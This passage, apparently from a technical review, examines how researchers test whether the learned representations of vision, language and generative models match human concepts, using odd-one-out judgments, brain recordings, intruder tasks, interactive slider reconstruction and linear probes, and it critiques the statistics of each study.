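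Noise had little effect on agreement up to at least 30 per cent of the noising steps. Beyond that, agreement fell unless the network also received the text "a photo of a" followed by the object's name. But at high noise levels almost nothing of the photograph remains, so most of the network's information about the object comes from the name. The similarities then largely reflect how the text encoder arranges words, which makes them a poor test of the image representation. An affine fit (a linear map plus a constant shift) improved agreement substantially, but the generators were still only slightly ahead of models trained on much less data and remained behind those trained on captions. Linhardt and colleagues note that a nonlinear map might extract more.

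*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) made the same comparison for text models. It used representations derived from a language model to predict the THINGS choices, and the accuracy stayed below a ceiling of 67.7 per cent. Researchers can also convert a network's activations into choices and extract dimensions from them, as SPoSE does for people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) did this by simulating 20 million odd-one-out choices from the second-to-last layer of a vision network. Researchers can then check which dimensions the network and people share, which a single accuracy figure can't show.

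### Results from a model's answers

Researchers can give the odd-one-out test directly to models that can follow instructions. This is often the only option for commercial models whose activations are not public. But the answers depend on everything between the representation and the output, including how well the model follows instructions, so they measure the latents only indirectly.

The largest such study is *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* by Du, Fu and colleagues (2024). They collected about 4.7 million choices each from ChatGPT-3.5, which received the objects' names and descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received the photographs. They used SPoSE to derive 66 dimensions from each model's choices.

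The dimensions predicted 56.7 per cent of ChatGPT's held-out choices and 63.4 per cent of Gemini's. Du and colleagues estimated the best possible accuracy by asking the same questions 14 to 25 times, which gave ceilings of 65.1 and 73.8 per cent. They describe the scores as 87.1 and 85.9 per cent of these ceilings, but that calculation counts correct guesses. Measured from chance, the dimensions achieved about 74 per cent of the possible improvement for both models, compared with 91 per cent for the human dimensions. These figures measure how well the dimensions describe each model's own behaviour, not how closely the models agree with people.

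The low ceilings are also odd, because the researchers used a setting that should make the models give nearly the same answer whenever a question is repeated. Something other than deliberate randomness, such as the order of the objects, may have affected the choices. It would be worth checking this before treating the answers as evidence of a stable representation.

Du and colleagues correlated each model's dimensions with the human dimensions across objects. Of the 66 dimensions for each model, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. Using a threshold of 0.2, they also counted 38 dimensions as shared by both models and people. Two dimensions with a correlation of 0.2 share only 4 per cent of their variance, so some of these matches may be weak. Dimensions for animals, food and technology appeared in both models and in people. The models tended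 to make finer categories, such as fruits and vegetables, where people had a single dimension for food.

ChatGPT lacked dimensions for colours and shapes. The human dimensions listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* include white, red, black, orange and tubular. Part of the gap comes from the test, because people saw photographs, while a dictionary-style description may not mention any of these properties. Still, other evidence suggests that models learn less about sensory properties from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words and found a better match for features that do not concern the senses or movement.

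Du and colleagues also compared two open models' answers with their activations, using 48 objects. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the object similarities derived from answers and from activations correlated at 0.55. Both matched human similarities about equally well, at 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for activations. For Qwen2-VL, which also processes images, the correlation between the two was only 0.38, and the answers matched human similarities much better than the activations did, at 0.70 against 0.42. But the activations came from the last layer of Qwen's visual part, whereas the answers came from the whole model. Its later layers may well arrange the objects in a more human-like way, so the study doesn't show that the answers are more human-like than the model's representations in general.

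Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used answers to find out what makes language models more human-like. They gave 77 open models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, 35,000 questions each about 128 THINGS objects. A question named one object and asked which of two others was more similar to it. From the answers, they placed the objects in a space with 30 dimensions, then rotated, rescaled and shifted this space to fit the human one as closely as possible. This procedure is called Procrustes alignment, and the score is

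$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{remaining squared distance between matching objects}}{\text{total squared variation in the human space}}.$$

Since the procedure rotates the space before scoring it, our mixed latents would score 1 against the separate ones.

Larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.45 between score and parameter count, but size had no further explanatory value once Studdiford and colleagues accounted for other differences between models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor and was associated with an $R^2$ about 0.13 higher. Wider internal layers and longer context windows also predicted higher scores. Training on images did not predict scores on its own but predicted lower scores after these adjustments, though few models had been trained this way. The main results were similar for 213 emotion words.

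Instruction tuning might change a model's representation, or it might only make the model better at answering the questions. A model without it could arrange the objects as people do but answer erratically, which would distort the space computed from its answers. Measuring activations before and after tuning could help separate the two explanations, but Studdiford and colleagues avoided activations because there is no accepted way to choose comparable layers across model families. They also note that their evidence is correlational. Models with higher scores on general tests usually matched people more closely. The strongest correlation, with a benchmark called BigBenchHard, was 0.74, so no single test accounted for all the differences in agreement. GPT-5.4 matched people less closely than some of the open models despite strong scores on other tests, while FastText, a simple method that assigns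 each word one fixed list of numbers, did notably well.

Familiar objects may also make the task too easy, since a model can rely on facts about them. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* avoided this by showing 18 people and GPT-4o 32 pictures of one shape in different materials. The people's choices matched the model's on 47 per cent of 1,193 triplets, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Both the people and the model set the same six pictures apart from the rest, so the agreement may come partly from a few obvious cases.

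### Categories within categories

The hammer example showed that a single correlation can combine good agreement between categories with poor agreement within them. The opposite also happens. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected odd-one-out choices at three levels. Coarse triplets contained broadly different things, fine triplets contained items from a single category, and boundary triplets tested whether people and models drew the same line between categories. The researchers tested vision models before and after further training on human-like similarities.

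| Level | Original models | After further training | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The original models did best at category boundaries and often worst on coarse comparisons, where one model was barely above chance. One network, for example, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. A model can therefore tell two categories apart very reliably and still group related categories poorly.

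To train the models further, Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted one large model to the THINGS choices, reaching 61.7 per cent accuracy against a ceiling of 66.7 per cent. They used this model to label many new triplets and trained the other models on the labels. The gains in the table therefore come from structure the researchers added, while the original scores reflect ordinary training. The added structure generalised to the new human judgments and often helped the models classify images from a single example. The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. On coarse triplets, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

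A model's score is how often it gives the most common human answer, while the last column measures how often people agree with one another. Some scores exceed human agreement, but this doesn't mean that those models understand human concepts better than people do. If 60 per cent of people choose the rock, and 25 and 15 per cent choose the other two options, two randomly chosen people agree only 44.5 per cent of the time, while a model that always chooses the rock scores 100 per cent.

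A tester can compare a model with an existing category hierarchy written by people, without asking for new judgments. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) do this by examining the model's mistakes and uncertainty. They assume that a model that organises concepts as people do will confuse an apple with other fruit more often than with a motorcycle. The tester matches each possible output to an entry in the hierarchy, enters the model's probabilities for one picture and adds them up from specific concepts to general ones. The value for "flower" is the sum of the values for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower.

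Suppose a model gives a picture a probability of 0.4 for tulip, 0.3 for rose and 0.3 for poppy. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1.57 bits. One level up the concept hierarchy, the probability of "flower" is 1 and the uncertainty is zero. If the other two candidates had been motorcycle and lamp, moving up to flower, vehicle and household object would leave all 1.57 bits. Boggust and colleagues call this reduction in uncertainty abstraction match. They also measure how often a model confuses two particular concepts and which parts of the hierarchy it prefers.

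Most of an image classifier's mistakes did not follow the human hierarchy. The model tended to group things by visual properties such as colour instead of by biology or use. For language models, the researchers matched the possible next words to WordNet, a large dictionary of word relations, to test thousands of words at different levels of generality. Four medical experts used the method on a set of clinical records and found places where the labels differed from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Such a mismatch can mean that the data or the hierarchy, rather than the model, needs correcting.

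Like the odd-one-out questions, abstraction alignment uses the model's outputs, so it can't locate a concept in the latents. It also needs a model that sometimes spreads its probability over several answers, since a model that puts it all on one answer shows nothing about its other categories. The published pseudocode can double-count a concept that has several parents in the hierarchy. If tomato appears under both fruit and vegetable, its probability is added twice to the total for food. The hierarchy is also a convention, and people's everyday judgments may differ from it.

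### Comparisons with brain recordings

RSA works the same way when one of the tables comes from brain activity. The researcher measures how differently the brain responds to two pictures and compares this with the distance between the model's representations of them. Du and colleagues did this with brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. Across the brain, the dimensions from Gemini's choices matched the table from brain activity about 85 per cent as well as those from human choices did, and ChatGPT's about 60 per cent as well.

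They also trained a separate predictor for each small volume of brain tissue. With this method, Gemini nearly equalled the human dimensions and ChatGPT reached about 90 per cent. A fitted predictor can reweight the dimensions as $W$ does, so part of the improvement probably comes from the fit. Fitting can also mix the dimensions, so good predictions don't show that any single latent corresponds to a particular brain area. A one-to-one comparison between latents and neurons would be a stricter test, because rotating the latents would break the match.

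In a comparison with the brain, the human data may themselves depend on a model. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* used a version of CLIP to predict values on the 66 human dimensions for photographs that nobody had judged. This avoids giving a green apple the values of a red one, but it may also favour models that resemble CLIP. A model's representations can also correlate with activity in visual areas even if the model doesn't process images. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgments have much the same structure for vision and language, and that this structure closely matches activity in high-level visual areas. Representations from language models accounted for the judgments best. Different systems can therefore agree with the brain because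 the things they represent are related in the same ways, even if the systems process them quite differently.

In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most brain-like parts of a model are also the ones it relies on to solve a task. People saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the missing eighth, here B. Electrodes on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity (EEG) while they looked. Seventeen language models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, completed the same patterns in words or symbols.

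The researchers examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on at each step. For each head, they took the 28 possible pairs of the eight patterns and correlated the differences between the head's outputs with the differences between people's average responses at the front of the scalp. To estimate how much a head matters for the answer, they scrambled the pattern in a prompt, restored that head's output from the intact prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Across the heads of a model, similarity to people's responses and effect on the answer had an average correlation of 0.017.

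The researchers then switched heads off in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off the same number of random heads. Removing the heads that mattered most for the answer reduced accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal did, with the largest difference when 12.5 per cent of heads were off. For the most brain-like heads, the extra loss peaked at 12.8 points, when 24.5 per cent were off. The brain-like heads therefore contributed something in most models, but similarity to the brain was a poor guide to which heads the task depended on.

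Some of the brain-like heads attended to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, the attention of the heads that best fitted this profile correlated with where people looked, at 0.32 to 0.42. Yet removing heads in order of how well they fitted the profile did less damage on average than removing random ones. The correlation is hard to interpret because the unrepeated symbol is also the correct answer in five of the eight patterns, so people may have looked at it because it was unrepeated or because it was the answer.

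Other heads attended to repeated symbols. Removing 130 of them from a Llama model reduced accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from later heads every time. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim in ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) that these heads help the model build an abstract sense of the pattern.

The weak relationship between a head's brain similarity and its importance may be partly due to noise. The Llama model has 5,120 heads, and each brain score is based on only 28 comparisons. If the heads and the comparisons were all independent, the best of 5,120 random heads would have an expected correlation of about 0.6. Some of the highest-ranked heads may therefore rank highly by chance, which would hide any link with importance. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that the 28 comparisons depend on one another, that some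 participants contributed more data than others, and that other electrodes or recording methods might pick out different heads. Removing a head can also understate its role if other heads perform the same function.

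## Having people read and use the latents

In most tests so far, people judge words or pictures, and the tester compares their answers with the latents afterwards. A tester can also show people what a latent does and see whether they can make sense of it. People can find a meaning in almost any set of examples, so a useful test needs answers that can be wrong.

### Finding the intruder

Topic models describe a collection of texts using latents called topics. A topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, and the model treats each document as a mixture of topics. In one model of newspaper articles, the most probable words in one topic included "film", "theater", "director" and "stage". Nobody supplies the topics in advance, so a tester has no correct list to compare them with. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) instead tested whether people could tell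 which words belonged to a topic.

Each question combined the five most probable words of a topic with an intruder, a word with a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another. The low probability makes the intruder unlikely to fit the topic, and the high probability in another topic keeps people from picking it just because it is rare. People saw the six words in random order and picked the one that did not belong. Most people readily pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but the intruder in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" is hard to identify because the words have little in common.

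The score for a topic, called model precision, is the share of raters who find the intruder:

$$\text{MP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}(i_s = \omega),$$

where $S$ is the number of raters, $i_s$ is the word that rater $s$ picks and $\omega$ is the intruder. If six of eight raters find it, the score is 0.75, against a chance rate of 1/6, or about 0.17. Eight people guessing independently would do this well on only about one topic in 2,300. Moderate scores are less convincing, because guessing alone would give about 13 per cent of topics a score of 0.375 or more. In a model with 50 topics, that is six or seven of them.

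A topic can score low even when people see a pattern in it. In one topic with the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", seven of eight raters picked "taxis" as the word that didn't belong. The model had put "taxis" in the topic, so their answer counted as wrong and the score was at most 0.125. But the raters had recognised a political theme that "taxis" did not fit. Testers should therefore report which words people pick as well as how often they are right.

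Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. They measured statistical fit by the probability a model gave to the words of unseen documents. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually had the best fit, but people did worst on its topics. Across the models, better fit tended to go with lower precision. The questions may explain part of this trend, since an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot. The trend may also not hold more widely, because they fitted only nine models to each collection. Still, the result is direct evidence that improving the fit can make latents harder for people to understand.

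A second test checks whether the model assigns topics to the right documents. Raters saw a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics. Three had high proportions in the document according to the model, and the fourth, the intruder, had a low one. Raters were asked to pick the intruder. The score, topic log odds, depends on how serious each mistake is. If the model gives the intruder a proportion of 0.01 and a rater picks a topic with 0.2, that rater contributes $\ln(0.01/0.2) \approx -3.0$. A correct choice contributes 0, so if half the raters make this mistake and the rest choose correctly, the document's average score is $-1.5$. Documents on a single subject, such as the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, while the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored poorly.

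Word intrusion does not show whether a model's topics differ from one another, because people could find the intruder in each of two nearly identical topics. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) proposes a task called Topic Word Mixing to test whether people perceive topics as distinct.

### What a traversal can hide

For image models, researchers usually show latent traversals, with a row of pictures for each latent they vary. But a row shows the latent's effect from only one starting point. For example, Ross and colleagues made a data set of curves, Sinelines, by adding a sine wave to a straight line:

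$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5).$$

Here $z_4$ sets the frequency of the wave and $z_3$ sets its height. When the height is near zero, changing the frequency has no visible effect, so a traversal of $z_4$ would wrongly suggest that it does nothing.

Choosing the rows after seeing them can make a bad latent look good. Suppose that changing a latent affects only the shape's size for 30 per cent of starting points, but also moves or rotates the shape for the rest. A researcher who tries 20 starting points will find about six rows where only size changes, enough for a convincing figure. If the researcher showed five starting points chosen at random, all five rows would look this clean only about once in 400 attempts. Fixing the starting points in advance and showing every latent avoids this problem.

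Showing people the pictures that activate a latent most strongly can mislead them in a similar way, because those pictures don't show where else the latent is active. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, trained image classifiers whose latents are on-off concepts that nobody labelled. On pictures of two handwritten digits, one concept corresponded to the digit 9, but the pictures that activated it most had a 9 in both places. Someone who saw only those pictures might have called it "double nine". In another of their models, a concept whose strongest examples were trucks was also active for a picture of a turtle.

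### Naming directions in an image generator

Researchers who name latents themselves know what they hope to find, so it is better to ask other people. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues did this in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021) for BigGAN, a GAN that generates scenes of a chosen class. They found 20 directions from each of 64 random starting points. Random directions tend to change many things at once, so they looked for directions that changed a particular layer's activations as little as possible. They applied each direction to cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets, which gave 5,120 pairs of pictures. Online workers then described the main differences within each pair in their own words.

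A typical description mentions several changes, such as more people, more colour and a blue sky. To find a direction for each word, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that the direction behind a description is roughly the sum of the directions for its words. If $W$ records which words each description contains and $D$ holds the directions, the word directions $E$ are those that minimise

$$\|WE - D\|^2 + \lambda\|E\|^2.$$

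The direction for "snow" is roughly what the directions described with "snow" have in common, after accounting for the other words in the descriptions.

To measure agreement, ten people described each of 600 directions. BLEU, a score for overlap in words and phrases, was lower for the selected directions than for random ones (7.17 against 8.86). BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, was slightly higher (0.393 against 0.375). People therefore used more varied words for the selected directions but agreed a little more about what had changed. Without the random directions for comparison, a reader might have taken 0.393 as a sign of considerable agreement.

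A recognition test with new pictures provides better evidence. Participants saw a starting picture and four altered versions, and picked the version that matched a word, so chance was 25 per cent. They were right 66 per cent of the time for new pictures of the class the direction came from, and 39 per cent for pictures of another class. The paper describes the second result as a majority, which its table contradicts. When two words had to apply at once, accuracy was 44 per cent.

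Accuracy varied widely between words. Among the most frequent words, people recognised 79 per cent of changes in attributes, nearly all of them to do with colour or light, but only 47 per cent of changes in geometry. In kitchens, accuracy was 100 per cent for "blue" and 13 per cent for "angle". The drop between classes also matters for whether the direction matches a concept. People use "brighter" for both kitchens and cottages, but making a kitchen brighter may require more lamps while making a cottage brighter may require stronger sunlight, so a direction that works only in kitchens covers only part of what people mean by the word.

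### Reconstructing a picture with sliders

Because naming a latent is easier than using it, Ross and colleagues developed interactive reconstruction, in which people have to control a model's output through its latents. The program takes the latents of two randomly chosen items, and the decoder draws both. The participant gets a slider for each latent of the first picture and moves the sliders until that picture matches the second. The picture changes immediately, and a number shows how close the match is. Participants can skip a question after 30 seconds, or 45 seconds for handwritten digits.

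For dSprites, the distance between the pictures $x$ and $x'$ is

$$d(x, x') = \frac{\sum_i |x_i - x'_i|}{\sum_i \big(|x_i| + |x'_i|\big)},$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels, and participants had to bring it down to 0.1. If each shape covers 100 pixels and 90 of them overlap, the pictures differ in 20 pixels and the distance is $20/200 = 0.1$, which is just close enough.

The program records the share of questions completed, the time taken, how far participants moved the sliders, and the total error over time, which is low if someone approaches the target quickly. Participants also rate the difficulty from 1 to 7.

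Ross and colleagues compared three models with five latents each on dSprites and on Sinelines. The first was an ordinary autoencoder, which does not penalize the information in its latents, the second was a VAE, and the third generated its output from the known factors. For each data set, 15 online participants attempted five reconstructions with each model.

| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Completion rate | Difficulty |
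|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | known factors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | known factors | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |

The results for the known factors are the best reference point, because people failed to complete a quarter of the dSprites questions even with perfectly separate latents. A completion rate of 0.51 is therefore better compared with 0.75 than with 1.

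Ranking the models by completion gave the same order as DCI disentanglement on both data sets. This is encouraging, but with three models the orders would match by chance one time in six on one data set and one time in 36 on both. The two VAEs also had the same DCI score, 0.40, but people found the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the known factors and the dSprites VAE nearly as hard as the autoencoder. In a small pilot study, one participant noticed that two latents of the dSprites VAE moved the shape diagonally, and another quickly found separate sliders for slope and height in the Sinelines VAE.

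Interactive reconstruction also works when nobody knows the true factors. Ross and colleagues used it to test five models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A different group of 15 people tried each model, and each person answered seven questions. The completion rate was 0.38 for the autoencoder, 0.40 for the VAE, 0.51 for InfoGAN and 0.62 for the β-TCVAE, a VAE with an extra penalty on dependence between latents. The highest rate, 0.73, was for a semi-supervised β-TCVAE, which received the digit labels during training and let people choose the digit directly. This result shows that people can use a distinction they already have when the model provides it, but not that the model found the distinction by itself.

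With ten latents instead of five, the completion rate was 0.35 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the semi-supervised model. These figures probably understate the difference, because the researchers excluded anyone who completed none of the seven questions. They kept 42 per cent of participants for the autoencoder and 88 per cent for the semi-supervised model. Counting everyone excluded as zero would lower the rates to about 0.15 and 0.62.

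Ten students also worked on the digits while thinking aloud, and they could label the sliders. Of the five who used models with five latents, only one labelled any latent of the autoencoder, but all five labelled at least one latent of the other two models. For the semi-supervised model, they called one latent "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit", and another "Rotation", "rotate", "ccw" (counterclockwise) and "LR Skew". The labels clearly overlap, although the experimenters judged the agreement themselves and did not correct it for chance.

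### Whether people understood the sliders

Participants could also succeed without understanding the sliders. When the sliders made no sense to them, several participants moved one slider at a time and watched whether the match improved. One said this took so little thought that they could "hold a conversation" at the same time. This strategy would work better with a model that draws only a narrow range of pictures, because there would be fewer wrong pictures to search through.

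Ross and colleagues considered this rival explanation and used reconstruction error as a rough guide to the size of the search space, because a model that reconstructs its inputs accurately can presumably produce a wider range of pictures. On MNIST, the autoencoder had the lowest error and the β-TCVAE the highest, which fits the explanation. But the semi-supervised model had a lower error than the β-TCVAE, and people still did better with the semi-supervised model. On Sinelines, the model with the known factors reproduced every curve exactly and had the highest completion rate.

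The Sinelines result is a stronger objection to the rival explanation than the MNIST result. On MNIST, the difference in completion between the two β-TCVAE models was only 0.11, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 among the 15 people in each group, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in difficulty, 3.4 against 5.0, was clearer. It would help to have a simple program move one slider at a time in the same way. If the program also did much better with the known factors, part of the human advantage would come from the geometry of the latents rather than from people understanding them.

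There is some direct evidence of understanding. People who said they understood the latents often knew which slider to move and in which direction. Performance also improved most consistently from question to question when people used the known factors or the semi-supervised model. With autoencoders it sometimes got worse, perhaps because people gave up.

### Guessing one latent at a time

Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler task. Participants saw one item and guessed whether a particular latent was low, medium or high, using either traversals or groups of examples for each level. Chance was 33 per cent. With examples from dSprites, people were right 75 per cent of the time for the known factors and 61 per cent for the autoencoder. On Sinelines, they were right 65 per cent of the time for the known factors and 81 per cent for the autoencoder. None of the differences met the researchers'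 strict threshold for statistical significance.

The task failed to separate the models because people could match pictures without working out what the latent did. The autoencoder's low and high examples sometimes varied so little that the answer was obvious. But some known factors were hard to judge from still pictures. For example, "low" and "high" rotations were hard to tell apart because a rotation near 0 looks almost the same as one near a full turn.

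The layout also mattered. When the pictures were in horizontal rows, participants struggled to judge a shape's horizontal position but judged its vertical position almost perfectly. The shape's sideways movement was easy to confuse with the step from one picture to the next. Sliders avoid both problems because people see the change over time and can try a latent from several starting points.

### Recent tests of concepts found without labels

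De Santis and colleagues adapted the intruder test to pictures and compared their model with an earlier one, BotCL. Their 72 participants each answered 18 questions, nine about each model. In one task, participants looked for the intruder among five pictures, where random guessing would be right at most 20 per cent of the time. In another, they saw four pictures of a concept and chose a fifth that belonged with them. They also named concepts in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern".

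The new model did better on all three tasks, with reported gains of up to 25 per cent in finding the intruder and up to 64 per cent in completing the set. Names for the same concept were also more alike, with similarity scores from a language model up to 0.35 higher. These are the largest gains, so we can't infer the average improvement from them.

People can also find the intruder without identifying the model's concept. In one sample question, the intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Someone could answer correctly by looking at colour even if the latent tracked the kind of animal. An intruder that differs from the other pictures in only one respect would be more informative, and the names people give can show which property they used.

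In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested concepts from a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Their method matches the activations for each word to the closest entry in a learned list of vectors, and treats each entry as a concept. For each review, they found the word that most influenced the classification and made a word cloud from all the words that shared its entry. Fourteen people saw only the word cloud and guessed how the model had classified the review.

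The guesses matched the model's classification 78 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for word clouds from a clustering method. Participants also agreed with each other more, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 against 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the study used only 19 reviews. Since participants mostly gave the same answers, the 266 guesses for each method contain much less information than 266 independent guesses would. The difference is equivalent to matching the model on about 15 of the 19 reviews instead of 10.

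Garg and colleagues conclude that people can recover the model's classification even when it is wrong, but the overall figure does not establish this. The model had classified roughly half of the reviews correctly. If people correctly guessed the model's classification for all of those, they would need to do so for only 54 to 59 per cent of the others to reach the same total. Separate results for correct and incorrect classifications would show whether the conclusion holds. People can also infer a positive classification from a word cloud full of praise, even if the cloud does not correspond to any more specific concept.

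### Language models as raters

Human raters are expensive, which *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* names as one of the main obstacles to intruder tests. As a result, researchers increasingly use language models instead. *S2WTM* (2025), for example, presents a new topic model and evaluates it with GPT-4, which rated how related the words in each topic were and attempted three intruder questions for each of 20 topics per model. GPT-4's success shows that a language model can find a pattern in the words, but people may not find the same one.

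*Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) concludes that a language model's ratings of how related a topic's words are have limited validity as a measure of how people interpret the topic. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the words in topics about students, freedom, women and Russia as "very related" in every case, although people interpreted these topics differently. Newer models may be better raters, but a three-point scale for relatedness would still leave out most of these differences.

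Using several language models doesn't necessarily help. Garg and colleagues had four of them rate concepts from four methods and measured the agreement between the models' rankings using Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. $W$ averaged 0.53 but ranged from 0.90 for a set of toxic comments to 0.23 for news articles. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the models agreed no better than chance on the news articles. Garg and colleagues' method received the highest average rating, 1.89, but clustering received 1.68, and the ratings had a standard deviation of nearly 0.9.

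People and language models both preferred the new method to clustering in that study, which gives the automated ratings some support. However, the two groups did different tasks, and people compared only two methods on one data set. To show that a language model can replace people, a tester would need to give both the same questions and check whether they choose the same intruders and make the same mistakes, not just whether their average scores are similar. For now, language models are best suited to screening large numbers of latents, with people checking a random sample of the results.

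### Learning a latent or already having the concept

Someone who succeeds at these tasks may have recognised a familiar concept or learned a new one during the test. In Ross and colleagues' pilot study, one participant identified the sliders for shape, size, rotation and position on the first question with the known factors, which strongly suggests that the participant already had these concepts. By contrast, two people independently labelled one β-TCVAE latent "3-5-6" and "3-5-blob", because it turned one digit into another. They agreed about what the slider did, but hardly anyone would have sorted digits that way beforehand.

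With enough practice, people could probably also learn to use the mixed latents $w_1$ and $w_2$ from earlier, each of which changes both size and position. They might then complete most reconstructions, although few people would think of either combination as a single property. That ability may be enough for someone who wants to control an image generator, but it would not show that the model has the concepts people use.

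A tester can separate the two cases by recording both performance on the first question and improvement on later ones. The tester can also have one group sort and describe the pictures before anyone sees the sliders, then have a second group label the sliders. If the second group's labels match distinctions the first group made without prompting, the latents probably correspond to concepts people already had. A third group could then receive only the labels and predict what each slider will do to a new picture.

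## Probing large models and changing their latents

People can try ten sliders one at a time, but nobody could try every activation in a large language model. Even Gemma 2 2B, a small one, has 2,304 activations in each of its 26 layers for every token. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things. A tester can start from a human concept and look for a direction in the activations that tracks it, or let an algorithm propose directions and then try to match them with concepts. Either way, the model may not use the direction for anything, so the tester also has to change the activations along it and see how the output changes.

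### Building a probe and checking it

To test whether a language model distinguishes impossible events from merely unusual ones, we first need examples of impossible events and near misses, which resemble the examples but fall outside the concept. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides a good set. Chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow is improbable and using fire is impossible. Chilling a drink using yesterday is inconceivable, because the phrase doesn't describe an event that could be possible or impossible. Only the last word changes, so topic and length cannot separate the categories.

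We then run many such sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer and train a probe on them. A simple version averages the differences between paired sentences,

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i^{+} - x_i^{-}),$$

where $x_i^{+}$ is the activation vector for an impossible event and $x_i^{-}$ the one for its improbable partner. For a new pair, the probe labels as impossible whichever sentence has the larger dot product with $\bar v$.

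A linear probe on 2,304 activations can usually fit any labels for up to 2,305 sentences, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training sentences means very little. Testing on new sentences is better, but the probe may still have learned that certain words, such as "fire", tend to occur in impossible events. To check for this, we can train a second probe on control labels, which are assigned to each final word at random and stay the same wherever the word appears. If the first probe is right 95 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent, memorising the label for each word could explain most of the first probe's success, but this is unlikely if the second is right only 55 per cent of the time.

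As with scores against labelled factors, we also train the same kind of probe on an untrained network. We count a probe's score on the trained model as evidence that the model learned something relevant only if it is higher than the score on the untrained network.

### A probe that reads the wrong property

A probe can pass both checks and still track something other than the concept. Suppose we train a probe for positive sentiment on equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, where 90 per cent of the positive ones are about science and 90 per cent of the negative ones are about the news. If the model's activations represent only the topic, the probe will learn to call science sentences positive and will be right 90 per cent of the time. It may fail on random labels, and an untrained network may represent topics poorly, in which case the probe will pass both checks.

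The mistake becomes obvious when we change how topic and sentiment are correlated. With equal numbers of all four combinations, the probe's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. If most positive sentences are about the news, it falls to 10 per cent. New contexts are therefore most useful if they break the correlations in the training set, which a random sample held out from the same set won't do.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked for this directly in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and trained a separate probe for each value, such as "past tense". Each probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the other three. When the researchers correlated two concepts in the training data, the probes got worse only once the correlation passed about 0.5. The correlation between topic and sentiment in our example is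 0.8.

### Improbable, impossible and nonsensical events

In eleven language models, Lepori and colleagues used the activations at the full stop to compute difference vectors for every pair of their four categories. They then tested the vectors on other data sets. The original impossible events broke laws of physics, like baking a cake inside a freezer, while some in the new data sets broke laws of biology, like being born with two wings. The original nonsensical sentences treated something abstract as a physical object, while the new ones treated an object as a person, as in "The laptop bought the teacher."

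In models with at least two billion parameters, the difference vectors classified new sentences at least as well as the probability the model assigned to the whole sentence, and sometimes much better. They also did better than random directions and the directions in which activations vary most. The researchers chose the best layer for those directions in the same way, so layer selection does not explain the advantage. Results for smaller models were mixed.

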